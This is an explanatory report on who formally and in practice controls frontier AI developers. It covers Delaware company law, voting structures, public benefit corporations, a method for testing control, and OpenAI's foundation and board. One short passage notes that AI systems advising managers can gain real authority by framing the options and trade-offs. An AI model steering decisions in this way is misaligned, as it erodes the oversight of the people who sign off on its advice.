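# Who Controls the Frontier AI Developers: Formal and De Facto Authority Compared

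## What it means to control an AI company

Control of a company is the power to decide what it does, or to choose and dismiss the people who decide. At a frontier AI developer, one of the handful of companies that build the most capable AI systems, this includes deciding which model to train next, how many chips to use, how much safety testing to do before release, and when to give the public access. Shareholders, boards, trusts or parent companies formally hold this power, but a founder or chief executive with fewer legal rights may make these decisions in practice.

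OpenAI, Anthropic and Google's parent company, Alphabet, are all Delaware corporations, so Delaware company law sets their basic rules. Other American states structure their company law in much the same way.

### From shareholders to the release of a model

Suppose a small company, Tern, trains language models. It has 1,000 shares, five directors and sixty employees. Its founder and chief executive, Holm, owns 200 shares. An investment fund owns 450, and employees and small investors own the remaining 350.

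Shareholders elect the directors, normally once a year. Under the Delaware Code's *Meetings, Elections, Voting and Notice*, each share carries one vote unless the company's charter (its founding document) provides otherwise, and the candidates with the most votes win. A bare majority is therefore enough to fill every seat. If the fund buys 51 more shares, it will have 50.1% of the votes. It can then give 501 votes to each of its five candidates, and no rival candidate can get more than 499. The founders can limit this advantage by writing cumulative voting into the charter, which lets a shareholder cast their votes for all five seats for a single candidate. At Tern, anyone with 167 shares could then be sure of electing one director.

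The directors manage the company or oversee those who do. They act as a group. Under the Delaware Code's *Directors and Officers*, a majority of the directors is enough for a valid meeting, and a majority of those present decides, unless the charter or bylaws (the company's internal rules) require more. If two of Tern's directors miss a meeting, two of the other three can carry a vote. The board ordinarily appoints the chief executive, sets the terms of the job and can end the appointment.

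As chief executive, Holm directs the rest. Tern rents 4,000 AI chips, and Holm assigns 3,000 of them to training the next model, 800 to serving customers and 200 to safety research. Holm also hires the head of research and picks the release date. The board can reserve decisions for itself, such as every release of a new model or every contract above $50 million. The chief executive usually makes any decision the board has not reserved.

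Shareholders vote on none of this. Some major transactions, such as mergers, need their consent as well as the board's, according to *The Delaware Way*, a guide on the state's corporate law website. A shareholder who objects to a release has no right to forbid it and would have to replace directors, who may then replace the chief executive. Holders of a majority of the votes can ordinarily remove directors at any time without giving a reason. But if the charter staggers the board, so that only some seats come up for election each year, shareholders can remove a director early only for cause, unless the charter provides otherwise. If Tern's seats came up in groups of two, two and one, a new majority owner would need two annual elections to be sure of electing three directors.

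### How votes come apart from ownership

A share class is a category of stock with its own voting rights, rights to elect directors and claims on profit. Suppose Tern's charter gives Holm's 200 shares ten votes each and every other share one vote.

| Holder | Shares | Part of the company owned | Votes at one per share | Votes if Holm's shares carry ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holm | 200 | 20% | 200 (20%) | 2,000 (71.4%) |
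| Investment fund | 450 | 45% | 450 (45%) | 450 (16.1%) |
| Employees and small investors | 350 | 35% | 350 (35%) | 350 (12.5%) |
| Total | 1,000 | 100% | 1,000 | 2,800 |

If Tern pays out $1 million in profit, Holm still receives $200,000, because profit is divided in proportion to shares owned. But Holm can now fill every board seat, even if the owners of the other 80% of the company object.

A founder can hold a majority of the votes with even less than 20% of the shares. If a fraction x of the shares carries ten votes each and the rest carry one, the ten-vote shares have a majority when 10x > 1 − x, or when x is greater than one eleventh (about 9.1%). At Tern, 91 such shares would outvote the other 909 by one vote. The founder's advantage shrinks as the company raises money by selling shares. If Tern sells 1,000 new one-vote shares, Holm owns 10% of the company and casts 52.6% of the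 votes. If it sells 1,200, Holm and the other shareholders have 2,000 votes each, so Holm no longer has a majority.

Besides setting the votes per share, a charter can give one class of shareholders the right to elect particular directors, whatever the other shareholders want. For example, Tern could issue a trust a single special share with no claim on profit but the right to elect three of the five directors. Holm's 71.4% would then elect only two directors. Holm also could not remove the trust's directors without cause, because the Delaware Code gives that power to the class that elected them.

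The trust in this example is a mission body, meaning a foundation, trust or committee that has no ordinary financial stake in the decision and holds power over a company to protect its stated purpose. Its strength depends on the clause that creates it. Amending a charter ordinarily takes a board resolution and a shareholder vote. If the other shareholders can remove the trust's special share without the trust's consent, they hold an override right, which is a right to cancel, replace or dissolve a body that otherwise has authority.

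If a large technology firm buys all of Tern's shares, the firm becomes Tern's parent and Tern becomes its subsidiary. A parent holds all or most of a subsidiary's voting shares. Tern's parent alone elects its board, so in effect the parent's management can hire and dismiss Holm. A parent may instead run an AI laboratory as a division, which has a head and a budget but no shares, and therefore no shareholders to elect a board.

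Tern becomes a controlled company if it lists its shares on a stock exchange while Holm keeps 71.4% of the votes. The term covers any listed company in which one holder or group has more than half of the votes for directors, and US exchanges excuse such companies from some of their rules on board independence. Delaware has a separate, wider test for a "controlling stockholder". A person can meet it with a majority of the votes or a contractual right to choose most of the board. A person can also meet it with one third of the votes and managerial authority, if the two together give the same power as a majority would. A chief executive with 34% of the votes might qualify, but one with 30% and no right to choose directors would not, no matter how much they dominated the company. Controlling-stockholder status matters mostly for deals between the company and the person who controls it. Shareholders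 can challenge such a deal in court unless disinterested directors or shareholders approved it, or its terms were fair.

### What a public benefit corporation's directors must do

Share classes and special seats determine who chooses the directors. A company's legal form also affects what those directors must aim for. OpenAI's operating company and Anthropic are both public benefit corporations, which are for-profit companies whose charters name a public benefit. Under the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations*, directors must balance the shareholders' financial interests, the best interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects, and the named benefit. Delaware introduced the form in 2013. According to *Delaware Public Benefit Corporations*, a note by the law firm Weil, nearly two dozen of these companies now trade on public markets or plan to.

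For thirteen years, no Delaware court explained in a written decision what the balancing duty requires when control of the company changes hands. Vice Chancellor Nathan Cook of the Court of Chancery, Delaware's trial court for company disputes, first did so on July 29, 2026, in *Drakes Landing Associates, L.P. v. Tilden Park Capital Management, L.P.* (Cook, 2026).

The case concerned MPower Financing, which lends to international students. Its loan terms required it to hold $17 million in cash by January 31, 2025, and it was running short. Two investment funds, Tilden Park and King Street, already held nearly $109 million of its debt and 25.5% of its common stock. They offered new money in a deal that let them convert debt into shares at $2.25 each, although the last financing round, in 2021, had valued a share at $15.50. Conversion would raise their holding to nearly 85%. The board handed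 the decision to a committee of three directors with no ties to the funds. Shareholders with more than half of the stock objected in writing and asked for a vote. The committee approved the deal without one, and some of the shareholders sued. The case ended before trial, so these facts come largely from the shareholders' complaint, which Cook had to take as true.

In an ordinary Delaware company, directors who sell control must seek the best price reasonably available for the shareholders. This is called the *Revlon* duty, after a 1986 case. Cook held that directors of a public benefit corporation have no such duty, because seeking only the highest price contradicts the instruction to balance three interests. Some lawyers had hoped for this reading. Morrison Foerster's *Delaware Court of Chancery Examines Fiduciary Duties of PBC Directors* (2026) describes a view of the public benefit corporation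 as a "sweet pill", a defence that lets a board reject a rich buyer who does not care about the mission.

The ruling does not oblige a board to use that defence. Suppose Tern is a public benefit corporation whose charter names the safe development of AI as its benefit. One bidder offers $900 million and intends to close the safety team, and another offers $700 million and will keep it. Tern's directors may accept either bid. Under the statute, they have done their duty if their decision is informed and disinterested and is not one that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". Cook read the last condition as a ban on waste, which in Delaware means a deal that gives the company essentially nothing for what it gives up. MPower, by contrast, had received cash it badly needed.

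The shareholders lost on the requirement that the directors' decision be "informed". They complained that the committee's adviser had not searched hard enough for a better offer, which concerns only the shareholders' money. They did not allege that the directors had failed to inform themselves about the other two interests, and they conceded that all three committee members were independent. Greco and Guarnera (2026), in *Del. Ruling Clarifies Public Benefit Corp. Fiduciary Duties*, liken this protection to the business judgment rule, the courts' practice of leaving honest and informed decisions to directors. Simmerman, Greecher and colleagues, in *Delaware Court of Chancery Issues First Decision Addressing Public Benefit Corporations*, expect boards that act without conflicts to have significant protection and flexibility. But the complaint was weak, and Cook left open whether a court might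 examine a better-pleaded case more closely by asking whether the directors' balancing fell within a reasonable range.

Few people can bring such a case. The directors' duty to consider the public benefit is not owed to the public, so a person harmed by Tern's model cannot sue them for neglecting it, though that person may have other claims against the company. Only shareholders can enforce the balancing duty, and they must together own at least 2% of the shares or, in a listed company, shares worth $2 million if that is less. For a private developer worth $500 billion, the threshold is $10 billion in stock, but it falls to $2 million once the company lists its shares. Even if shareholders can sue, the Delaware Code does not treat a director's failure to balance the three interests as bad faith or disloyalty unless the director has a conflict of interest or the charter provides otherwise.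 That limits the risk of personal liability, since charters commonly shield directors from damages for mere carelessness. The company must report to its shareholders on its public benefit at least every two years, but it need not publish the report unless its charter or bylaws require it.

A developer's status as a public benefit corporation therefore gives its directors more discretion. Whether they favour safety or revenue depends on who they are, which in turn depends on who appoints them.

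### Formal and de facto control

Formal control is the legal right to make a decision, or to appoint and remove those who make it. De facto control is the demonstrated ability to determine the decision, with or without the legal right.

At Tern, different people can hold formal and de facto control. Suppose the trust's three directors vote to postpone a new model for more safety tests. Holm objects, forty of the sixty employees threaten to follow Holm to a competitor, and the firm that rents Tern its chips refuses to extend credit unless the model goes on sale. A week later the board withdraws the postponement. The trust still elects three directors, and those directors can still dismiss Holm, so formal control has not changed. But Holm had de facto control over this decision, with help from the employees and the chip supplier, who had no vote.

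Pressure of this kind can turn into legal rights. At MPower, the two funds began with a quarter of the stock and two of the nine board seats, and those two directors abstained when the board first voted on the offer. The funds' bargaining power came from the debt and the approaching deadline. An agreement that came with the financing gave them the right to appoint seven directors, and Cook records that the company now needs their written consent to hire or fire managers, issue stock or take on debt.

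American regulators also look beyond share counts. The securities rule *17 CFR § 230.405* (2004) defines control as direct or indirect power over a company's management and policies. Under the more explicit rule for reviewing foreign investment, eCFR's *§ 800.208 Control*, a person may have control through a dominant minority of the votes, a special share, a contract or an informal arrangement to act together, "whether or not exercised". Because unexercised power counts, the regulators' idea of control is broader than de facto control, which requires that the person has actually prevailed at least once.

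### The developers in December 2026

The most recent change among the heads of the American laboratories was at Google DeepMind, where Demis Hassabis stepped down as chief executive in August 2026 (Nolan, *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role*, 2026). He became the laboratory's chair and Alphabet's chief scientist, and Koray Kavukcuoglu took charge of it, according to Free Press Journal's *Alphabet's AI Leadership Overhaul* (2026).

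| Developer | Legal entity | Who runs the AI work | At the top on paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | OpenAI Group PBC | Sam Altman, chief executive | OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit that appoints the board |
| Anthropic | Anthropic, PBC | Dario Amodei, chief executive | Long-Term Benefit Trust, a mission body with the right to elect directors |
| Google DeepMind | Division of Google LLC, a subsidiary of Alphabet Inc. | Koray Kavukcuoglu, senior vice president | Larry Page and Sergey Brin, the founders with the largest blocks of Alphabet votes; Sundar Pichai is chief executive |
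| Meta | Meta Platforms, Inc. | Alexandr Wang, chief AI officer | Mark Zuckerberg, holder of most of the votes |
| xAI | Part of Space Exploration Technologies Corp. (SpaceX) | Elon Musk, chief executive of SpaceX | Elon Musk, holder of most of the votes |
| DeepSeek | Hangzhou DeepSeek Artificial Intelligence Basic Technology Research Co., Ltd. | Liang Wenfeng, founder and chief executive | Liang Wenfeng, controlling shareholder |
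| Alibaba (Qwen models) | Alibaba Group Holding Limited | Eddie Wu, chief executive | Alibaba Partnership, a group of senior managers with the right to nominate most of the board |

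## How to find out who is in control

In the 1950s and 1960s, American social scientists argued over how to find out who runs a city. Some looked at who held the important offices, and others asked well-placed residents who had power. According to the sociologist Domhoff, the political scientist Robert Dahl and his allies rejected both methods because neither tested its claims against specific decisions. Dahl studied decisions on urban redevelopment, public education and party nominations in New Haven, Connecticut. The most influential people were different in each area, according to Baldwin's *The Faces of Power Revisited*.

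The procedure for an AI company uses both offices and decisions as evidence. The first three steps establish who has formal control, and the last three test who has de facto control.

### Step 1: Collect the documents

| Document | What to look for | Is it public? |
|---|---|---|
| Charter and bylaws | Votes per share, board seats that one share class fills, rules for amendment | Delaware charters are; a private company's bylaws usually are not |
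| Prospectus, the document with which a company offers shares to the public | Each share class and its rights, the largest holders, the company's own account of the risks | Yes, once the company files it publicly |
| Annual proxy statement, which shareholders receive before they vote | Candidates for the board, the largest holders' votes, deals between the company and its insiders | Yes, for most companies listed in the US |
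| Trust, shareholder and investment agreements | Who chooses the trustees, who can dissolve the trust, what investors can veto | Often secret, in whole or in part |
| Undertakings, which are promises a company has made to a regulator | Limits on who may sit on the board or on what the company may change | Varies |

Each document needs a date and a note of whether it is in force. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on October 26, is a preliminary prospectus, with a cover warning that the information is incomplete and may change. It describes a special founders' share that the company would issue just before its listing. Anthropic (2026) announced on November 20 that the offering had closed, so the final prospectus and the new charter are now better evidence than the October draft.

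Published documents can have gaps too. In *Microsoft Corporation’s partnership with OpenAI, Inc* (2025), the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) examined whether Microsoft had come to control OpenAI. The CMA removed confidential passages before publication at the companies' request. Readers learn that Microsoft "does however enjoy a right", but the rest of the sentence is blank. An investigator should list a gap like this as an unknown power, without assuming that a secret agreement gives its holder either nothing or everything.

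### Step 2: Write down who appoints and removes whom

For each office, the investigator notes who fills it, who can remove its holder and on what grounds, when the term ends, and who fills a vacancy before then. The easiest starting point is the person who runs the AI work. From there, the investigator works upwards to the people whom nobody else can remove.

At Tern, the trust elects three of the five directors. Suppose it has three trustees, who choose their own successors and can act by majority. Then two trustees can replace three directors, who can replace Holm. But if the trust agreement lets Tern's board dismiss a trustee, the trustees and the board can remove each other, and the outcome might depend on who called a meeting first.

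The right to appoint directors and the right to remove them can belong to different people. A body that can appoint directors but not remove them has little power over a director who sides with the chief executive once appointed. Anthropic's trust can generally both appoint and remove a majority of the board, according to the company's S-1.

### Step 3: Find every override right and who can amend the rules

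An override right can cancel any power on the list from step 2. The right may be in the charter or a separate contract. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that Anthropic's founders and employees can together overrule the trust.

The number of votes needed can decide whether an override right is a real threat. Suppose Tern's charter lets holders of 75% of the votes cancel the trust's special share. With ten votes per share, Holm has 2,000 of the 2,800 votes and needs 2,100, so the owners of any 100 ordinary shares could supply the rest. If the threshold were 85%, Holm would need 2,380 votes, which is 380 more than Holm has. The employees and small investors have only 350 votes in total, so Holm could not cancel the share without the investment fund's votes.

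The investigator should then ask who can change the threshold. If it is set in an agreement that a simple majority can amend, Holm could lower it and then cancel the share. The investigator should also list rights that begin or end on an event, such as a stock market listing, a founder's departure or the repayment of a loan, even if the event has not happened.

### Step 4: Choose contested decisions

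In a contested decision, those with a claim to authority want different things, so the outcome shows who prevailed. *Two Faces of Power* (Bachrach and Baratz, 1962) quotes Dahl's rough test of a person's influence, which counts how often the person pushes through a policy against opposition, vetoes someone else's, or starts one that nobody opposes. Unopposed policies are weak evidence of control, because anyone might have succeeded with them.

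Four kinds of decision test different powers:

- Dismissing the chief executive. This is the board's most important right over management, but using it may set off a revolt. OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, and the company announced his return four days later.
- Holding back a model. A delay costs revenue and may help competitors, so it shows whether anyone can put safety first when the chief executive or the investors want to release.
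- Committing money and computing power. Contracts for chips and data centres can run for years and bind whoever runs the company next. They also give suppliers leverage. The CMA found that Microsoft could use its supply of computing power to exert a high degree of influence over OpenAI.
- Refusing a government. A state may demand access to a model, a change in its behaviour or an end to its sale abroad. A refusal puts the whole company at risk, and shows who inside it is able to take that risk. Compliance is harder to interpret, because the company's leaders may have agreed with the demand.

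The investigator needs at least one decision of each kind, since the person who prevails on budgets may lose on releases, as Dahl found with schools and redevelopment. If a developer has never faced one kind of decision, a second example of another kind does not fill the gap. The investigator also needs to establish what each side wanted before the outcome was known, because people who lose an argument often present the result afterwards as a compromise.

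### Step 5: Record what happened to the formal right

For each decision, the investigator asks what the body with the formal right to make it did. Suppose Tern's board has reserved the right to approve every release.

| Result | Meaning | Example at Tern |
|---|---|---|
| Decided | The body made the choice, and it stood | The directors vote for a three-month delay, and Holm delays the model |
| Ratified | The body approved a choice that someone else had made | Holm brings a release date to the board, which approves it without changes |
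| Bypassed | Someone acted without the body's approval | Holm releases the model and tells the directors the next day |
| Overruled | The body made a choice, and others forced it to give way or cancelled it | The directors vote for a delay and withdraw it when the employees threaten to leave |

"Ratified" is the hardest result to interpret. The directors may have studied the plan and liked it, or they may have had no means of judging it. Minutes and board papers may help to distinguish these cases by showing how long the directors had the proposal, whether they saw an alternative, and whether Holm changed anything after they asked questions.

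The investigator also has to separate influence from control. UK merger law recognises three levels of control: a controlling interest, de facto control and "material influence". The CMA treats de facto control as the ability to determine a company's policy, and material influence as the ability to affect it. It concluded that Altman might not have got his job back without Microsoft's support. But it did not regard Microsoft as the driver of events, because Altman, OpenAI's executives and its staff had each played an important part. When recording an overruled decision, the investigator should therefore name everyone whose pressure contributed and note whether any of them could have succeeded alone.

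### Step 6: Rank the evidence

Evidence about AI companies comes from people with an interest in the result. A reasonable ranking, from strongest to weakest, is:

1. Sworn testimony, court findings and securities filings, because false statements in them can bring legal penalties.
2. Emails, messages and minutes from the time of the decision, when a court or regulator has published or described them.
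3. The company's announcements and its arguments to regulators.
4. Accounts by named participants outside court.
5. Press reports that rely on several anonymous people.
6. Press reports that rely on one anonymous person.

The order is a starting point, and the best source depends on what the investigator wants to know. A securities filing is excellent evidence of who can elect directors but rarely shows who won an argument. An email sent on the day of the argument may be better evidence of that than testimony given three years later.

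Companies' arguments about control can change with their interests. OpenAI first told the CMA that Microsoft had neither material influence nor de facto control over it, but later gave the regulator examples of Microsoft using its leverage. Microsoft acknowledged that it had been able to materially influence OpenAI since 2019. The CMA compared both companies' accounts with internal documents, including some from before the dispute over Altman, rather than accepting either one.

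Sworn evidence also has limits. *Under Threat of Perjury* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports on Mira Murati's deposition in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. Murati, the company's former chief technology officer, testified that Altman had wrongly told her that OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a model to skip an internal safety board. Her testimony is one participant's memory of a conversation, and it does not establish that the model skipped the review. The article relies on another outlet's account of the deposition, so the transcript would be better evidence. A jury later rejected Musk's lawsuit (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*), but the verdict does not settle whether Murati's account is right.

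Anonymous accounts are still useful for finding decisions to study. But several of them may come from the same faction, so agreement among them is weaker evidence than it seems.

### Why the better-informed person often decides

A board may approve nearly everything a chief executive proposes, even when nobody threatens the board. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) explains this by the chief executive's better information. It calls the right to decide "formal authority" and effective control over decisions "real authority", terms that correspond closely to formal and de facto control.

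In their model, a superior has the right to choose among several possible projects, and a subordinate can propose one. Each investigates and learns either what every project would bring or nothing. The superior succeeds with probability E and the subordinate with probability e. An informed superior picks the project she likes best. An uninformed superior accepts the subordinate's proposal, because a project she picked blindly might be much worse. If neither learns anything, they do nothing.

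Suppose Tern's board is choosing a plan for its next model. The directors meet six times a year and have a 20% chance of understanding the options well enough to choose (E = 0.2). Holm works on the options every day and has a 90% chance (e = 0.9).

| Situation | Probability | In this case |
|---|---|---|
| The board is informed and chooses | E | 0.20 |
| Only Holm is informed, and Holm's choice stands | (1 − E)e | 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72 |
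| Neither is informed, and nothing happens | (1 − E)(1 − e) | 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08 |

Holm's choice stands 72% of the time, although the board could reject any of these plans. If the board gave Holm the final say, and both stayed as well informed as before, the figure would rise to 90%. The 18-point difference is E × e, the chance that both are informed, which is the only case in which it matters who has the formal right.

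Holm's success does not always hurt the board, because the two may want the same plan. Suppose they do half the time. Suppose also that the board's favourite plan would earn Tern $100 million, and that Holm's favourite would earn nothing when the two differ. The board can then expect 0.2 × $100 million + 0.72 × $50 million = $56 million, before the cost of investigating. In 36% of all cases, Tern follows a plan that the board would have rejected if it had understood the options.

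In the model, a board might also choose to remain poorly informed. If the directors know nothing, they can expect 0.9 × $50 million = $45 million from relying on Holm, so full knowledge would be worth another $55 million. If they shared Holm's preferences 90% of the time, full knowledge would be worth only $19 million. A board that trusts its chief executive therefore has less reason to check. Checking also has a drawback, because a subordinate who expects the superior to intervene has less reason to look for good projects.

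Aghion and Tirole identify several conditions that increase a subordinate's real authority. A superior with many subordinates has less time for each. A superior is also more likely to approve an urgent proposal, because there is little time to investigate it. When several superiors share the profits, each may leave the checking to the others. To judge who controls an AI developer, it therefore helps to know how many other businesses any parent company oversees, how many days before a release the directors receive the test results, and whether those directors have technical staff who do not report to the chief executive.

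The basic model depends on strong assumptions:

- All the projects look alike at first, and at least one is bad enough that an uninformed person would rather do nothing than guess.
- Information is all or nothing, and one person's success in finding it does not affect the other's chances.
- The superior and subordinate cannot write a contract in advance that specifies which project to choose.
- The subordinate does not respond to financial incentives.
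- The subordinate's favourite project is, on average, better for the superior than no project.
- The superior can overrule the subordinate, who then complies.

If the subordinate's project might do serious harm, an uninformed superior has more power than the formula implies. She can refuse to approve anything until the subordinate provides verifiable evidence that the project is not the harmful one. A safety committee could do this by demanding test results before a release. The last assumption fails when Holm's employees threaten to resign, because the directors can give an order but cannot enforce it. The formula measures control that comes from information, not from threats.

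*Behavioural feasible set* (2026) extends the same idea from human subordinates to AI systems that advise managers. A system that proposes the options and frames the trade-offs can acquire real authority even if a manager signs off on every decision. If a developer relies on its own models for planning, an investigator would need to ask who sets the instructions for those models and who checks their advice.

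### Common errors

The most common error is to draw a firm conclusion from a power that nobody has used. In New Haven, a citizens' commission never vetoed the mayor's redevelopment proposals. Dahl took this as evidence that it was virtually powerless. Bachrach and Baratz replied that it might equally have been so powerful that the mayor never proposed anything it would oppose. A trust that has never removed a director could likewise be powerless, or so powerful that it has never needed to. Counting vetoes does not show which is true because, as Aghion and Tirole warn, subordinates may drop plans that they expect to fail.

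Sometimes there is evidence of whether Holm takes the directors' likely objections into account. If an email shows that Holm cancelled a June release because the trust's directors would have blocked it, their power to block it affected the decision even though they never used it. If Holm repeatedly proposed things the directors were known to dislike and they approved them all, that power probably had no effect. If Holm's proposals become more cautious soon after a strict new director joins, the board may be influencing them.

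Without evidence of this kind, the entry should be "untested". *Nondecisions and Power* (1975) objects that Bachrach and Baratz's approach does not help empirical research and encourages a concern with minutiae. This is a real danger because someone who believes in a hidden ruler can explain away any evidence, even a defeat for the visible leaders, by supposing that the ruler wanted that result. An investigator should credit a silent party with power only when they can identify a plan that the party changed.

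An unused right may disappear. According to the UK's Competition and Markets Authority, Microsoft once had the right to appoint a director to OpenAI's nonprofit board but never used it, and the companies' 2023 agreements no longer included it. Microsoft's influence came from its money, computing power and contracts, so the unused right was a poor guide to how much influence it had.

The other major error is to judge only from crises. Crises are easier to study than budget meetings because they produce testimony, leaked messages and a clear winner, but they may unite people who seldom act together. Employees who threaten to resign en masse over a chief executive's dismissal are unlikely to do so over every chip contract. A single defeat may therefore make the board look weaker than it normally is.

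A crisis can also make a superior look stronger, because some superiors deliberately leave lesser matters to subordinates and step in only when the stakes are high. Aghion and Tirole distinguish this restraint from approving a proposal out of ignorance. A parent company that blocks one dangerous release may have left the previous twenty to the head of its laboratory. Someone who studied only the blocked release would conclude that the parent directs the work.

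The CMA looked at how Microsoft and OpenAI had worked together over several years as well as at the events of November 2023. A study of an AI developer can do the same by including decisions from an uneventful year, such as its research budget, largest chip order and release schedule. These decisions can also affect who gets their way in the next crisis. If Holm signs a chip contract that Tern can pay for only by releasing a model in June, the directors will find it much harder to vote for a delay in May.

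## OpenAI: the nonprofit foundation and the chief executive

The OpenAI Foundation, a charity, formally controls OpenAI. It appoints every director of OpenAI Group PBC, the company that builds and sells the models, and those directors appoint the chief executive, Sam Altman. The foundation has no shareholders and its directors fill their own vacancies, so nobody else can vote them out. OpenAI's board has dismissed Altman once, in November 2023, and he returned within five days.

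### How the foundation kept control

OpenAI began as a nonprofit in 2015 and created a for-profit subsidiary in 2019, which the nonprofit managed. In December 2024 the company proposed to end this arrangement by turning the business into a public benefit corporation that ran itself, while the nonprofit did charitable work in health care, education and science. The nonprofit would have had no more power over the company than any minority shareholder, according to *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) by Not For Private Gain, a coalition of advocates critical of the restructuring.

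The attorneys general of California and Delaware oversee charities in their states, and both reviewed OpenAI's public proposal to end the nonprofit's control. In May 2025 OpenAI (2025) wrote to California that the nonprofit's board had decided to keep control after consulting civic leaders and both attorneys general. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) attributes the change to "engagement and prompting" by the two offices. Each side had reason to claim credit, but OpenAI dropped the proposal while both offices were reviewing it, which is good evidence that they could affect the company's structure.

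Eyes on OpenAI, a coalition of more than 60 California nonprofits, wanted OpenAI to transfer its assets to an independent charity, LAist reported. The attorneys general instead let the restructuring go ahead on October 28, 2025, subject to 20 commitments.

### The shares that choose the board

The foundation's power comes from Class N common stock, a share class that it alone holds. Under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), the foundation's board has the sole power to appoint the company's directors and can also remove them.

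The foundation can appoint and remove the company's directors, but the other stockholders can also remove them. Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* described the foundation as having the sole power to do both, which is true only of appointments. According to Not For Private Gain, the other stockholders need a two-thirds vote and cannot remove more than a third of the board, or three of the nine directors, in any twelve months. The foundation then chooses the replacements.

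Such a vote would be hard to win against the foundation's wishes. When the restructuring closed, the foundation owned 26% of the company, Microsoft roughly 27%, and employees, former employees and other investors the remaining 47%, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*. If each ordinary share carries one vote and the foundation votes against removal, the other shareholders would need 66.7 of their 74 percentage points, or about 90% of their stock, which they could not reach without Microsoft. But the foundation cannot block a removal alone, because that takes a third of the votes. It would need allies with a little over 7%.

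That gap grows as the company issues stock. OpenAI raised $122 billion in March 2026 at a valuation of $852 billion. Not For Private Gain (2026) estimates that the foundation's stake fell to about 22.3% if all of that money bought new shares. In that case, the foundation would now need allies holding about 11%. Stockholders cannot use their right to choose the board, but it could still discourage a director from opposing a very profitable release.

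The company also needs the foundation's written approval to:

- change its mission or its corporate governance guidelines
- merge, or sell material assets
- issue more Class N stock, or create other stock with a vote on directors, apart from some issues of Class B stock
- amend its charter or bylaws in a way that singles out the Class N holder for harm.

Together these rights prevent the company's management from diluting the foundation's control without the foundation's consent. Under the memorandum, the foundation's board alone decides whether to give up the Class N stock. The foundation must notify the California attorney general at least 21 days before agreeing to a change of control, a new mission or a material cut in the Class N rights. The attorney general can hire experts at the foundation's expense during that time and could go to court, but the memorandum does not require the attorney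 general's approval.

The foundation also has an unusually large amount of money at stake for a mission body. A tax filing valued its holding at about $167 billion at the end of 2025, according to a New York Times report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026). About $140.2 billion was equity, and the other $26.8 billion was the right to receive more shares if OpenAI's share price rises more than tenfold over fifteen years. Not For Private Gain warns that this reward could bias the foundation towards speed when the public would benefit from caution. The directors cannot keep the money for themselves, so the temptation is weaker than for an ordinary investor. But a delay that lowers the share price would shrink the foundation's budget for medical research and its other causes.

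### Two boards with nine members in common

Nine of the foundation's eleven directors make up the company's entire board. The other two, Zico Kolter and Paul Christiano, can observe the company's board meetings but cannot vote.

| Director | Vote on the company's board | Business tie identified by Not For Private Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Bret Taylor, chair of both boards | Yes | Chief executive of Sierra, which builds chatbots with OpenAI's models |
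| Sam Altman, chief executive of the company | Yes | Investments in OpenAI's partners and suppliers, including Helion Energy |
| Adam D'Angelo | Yes | Chief executive of Quora, whose Poe service is a major OpenAI customer |
| Sue Desmond-Hellmann | Yes | None listed |
| Paul Nakasone | Yes | None listed |
| Adebayo Ogunlesi | Yes | His firm is a partner in a $30 billion fund for AI data centres |
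| Nicole Seligman | Yes | None listed |
| David Vélez | Yes | Head of Nubank, an OpenAI customer |
| Robin Vince | Yes | Head of BNY, an OpenAI customer |
| Zico Kolter | No | None listed |
| Paul Christiano | No | Joined after the coalition's review |

If all eleven of the foundation's directors vote, a decision takes six votes. Kolter and Christiano would therefore need the support of four shared directors, who sit on both boards, to replace anyone on the company's board, and those four would be voting on their own colleagues. The shared directors can outvote Kolter and Christiano on any question, including whether to give up the Class N stock. The company's board can dismiss Altman with five of its nine votes, and Altman holds one of the nine.

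OpenAI defends the overlap as a way to avoid "fragmented governance" and to advance the mission and commercial success together. This is partly right, since two separate boards might fight over budgets, and a foundation whose directors never attended the company's meetings would know little about the company. But the overlap also makes the foundation a poor check on the company's board, because a director who approved a decision at the company is unlikely to punish it at the foundation. The memorandum's remedy is yearly training on the directors' duties to each body.

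Business ties add to the problem. A majority of the company's directors must be independent, meaning that they are not employees and have no relationship that could compromise their judgment. The company's board decides who meets this test. *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical review published a year after the agreements, reports that Altman, D'Angelo and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, all own shares in the chip company Cerebras, with which OpenAI has a $20 billion contract. A director with such an interest may still vote honestly, but most of the people who would judge the conflict at the foundation also sit on the company's board.

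The attorneys general gave OpenAI a year to appoint a second director who would sit on the foundation's board but not the company's. OpenAI first planned to meet the requirement by moving a director off the company's board. Instead, on September 9, 2026, seven weeks before the deadline, the OpenAI Foundation appointed Christiano, a prominent AI safety researcher who had led research at OpenAI until 2021. In July, the company had added Vélez and Vince to both boards as it prepared for a possible stock market listing (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms*).

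Christiano's appointment clearly satisfies Delaware's condition, which calls for at least two foundation directors who are not on the company's board. California's memorandum requires that "at least one current NFP director", besides the committee chair, serve only on the nonprofit's board. Christiano qualifies if "current" means a director at the time of the deadline, but not if it means someone already on the board in October 2025. Even the critical *OpenAI Report Card* accepts that OpenAI met the requirement. Appointing a newcomer rather than moving an existing director off the company's board did affect the balance of votes. Before July the foundation had eight directors, seven of them shared. Moving one would have left six shared directors and two independent of the company's board, whereas now there are nine and two.

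### What the safety committee can stop

OpenAI's charter exempts questions of safety and security from the balancing duty of a public benefit corporation. On these questions, the company's directors may consider only the mission, which is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity. If a release would bring in $1 billion but tests show a serious danger, the directors may not count that revenue in its favour.

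The rule bars directors from acting for one reason, but it does not require a particular decision. A director could argue that a delay would hurt the mission by letting a less careful competitor take the lead, or by keeping a useful medical tool from patients. An outsider would find it hard to show that revenue was the director's real motive.

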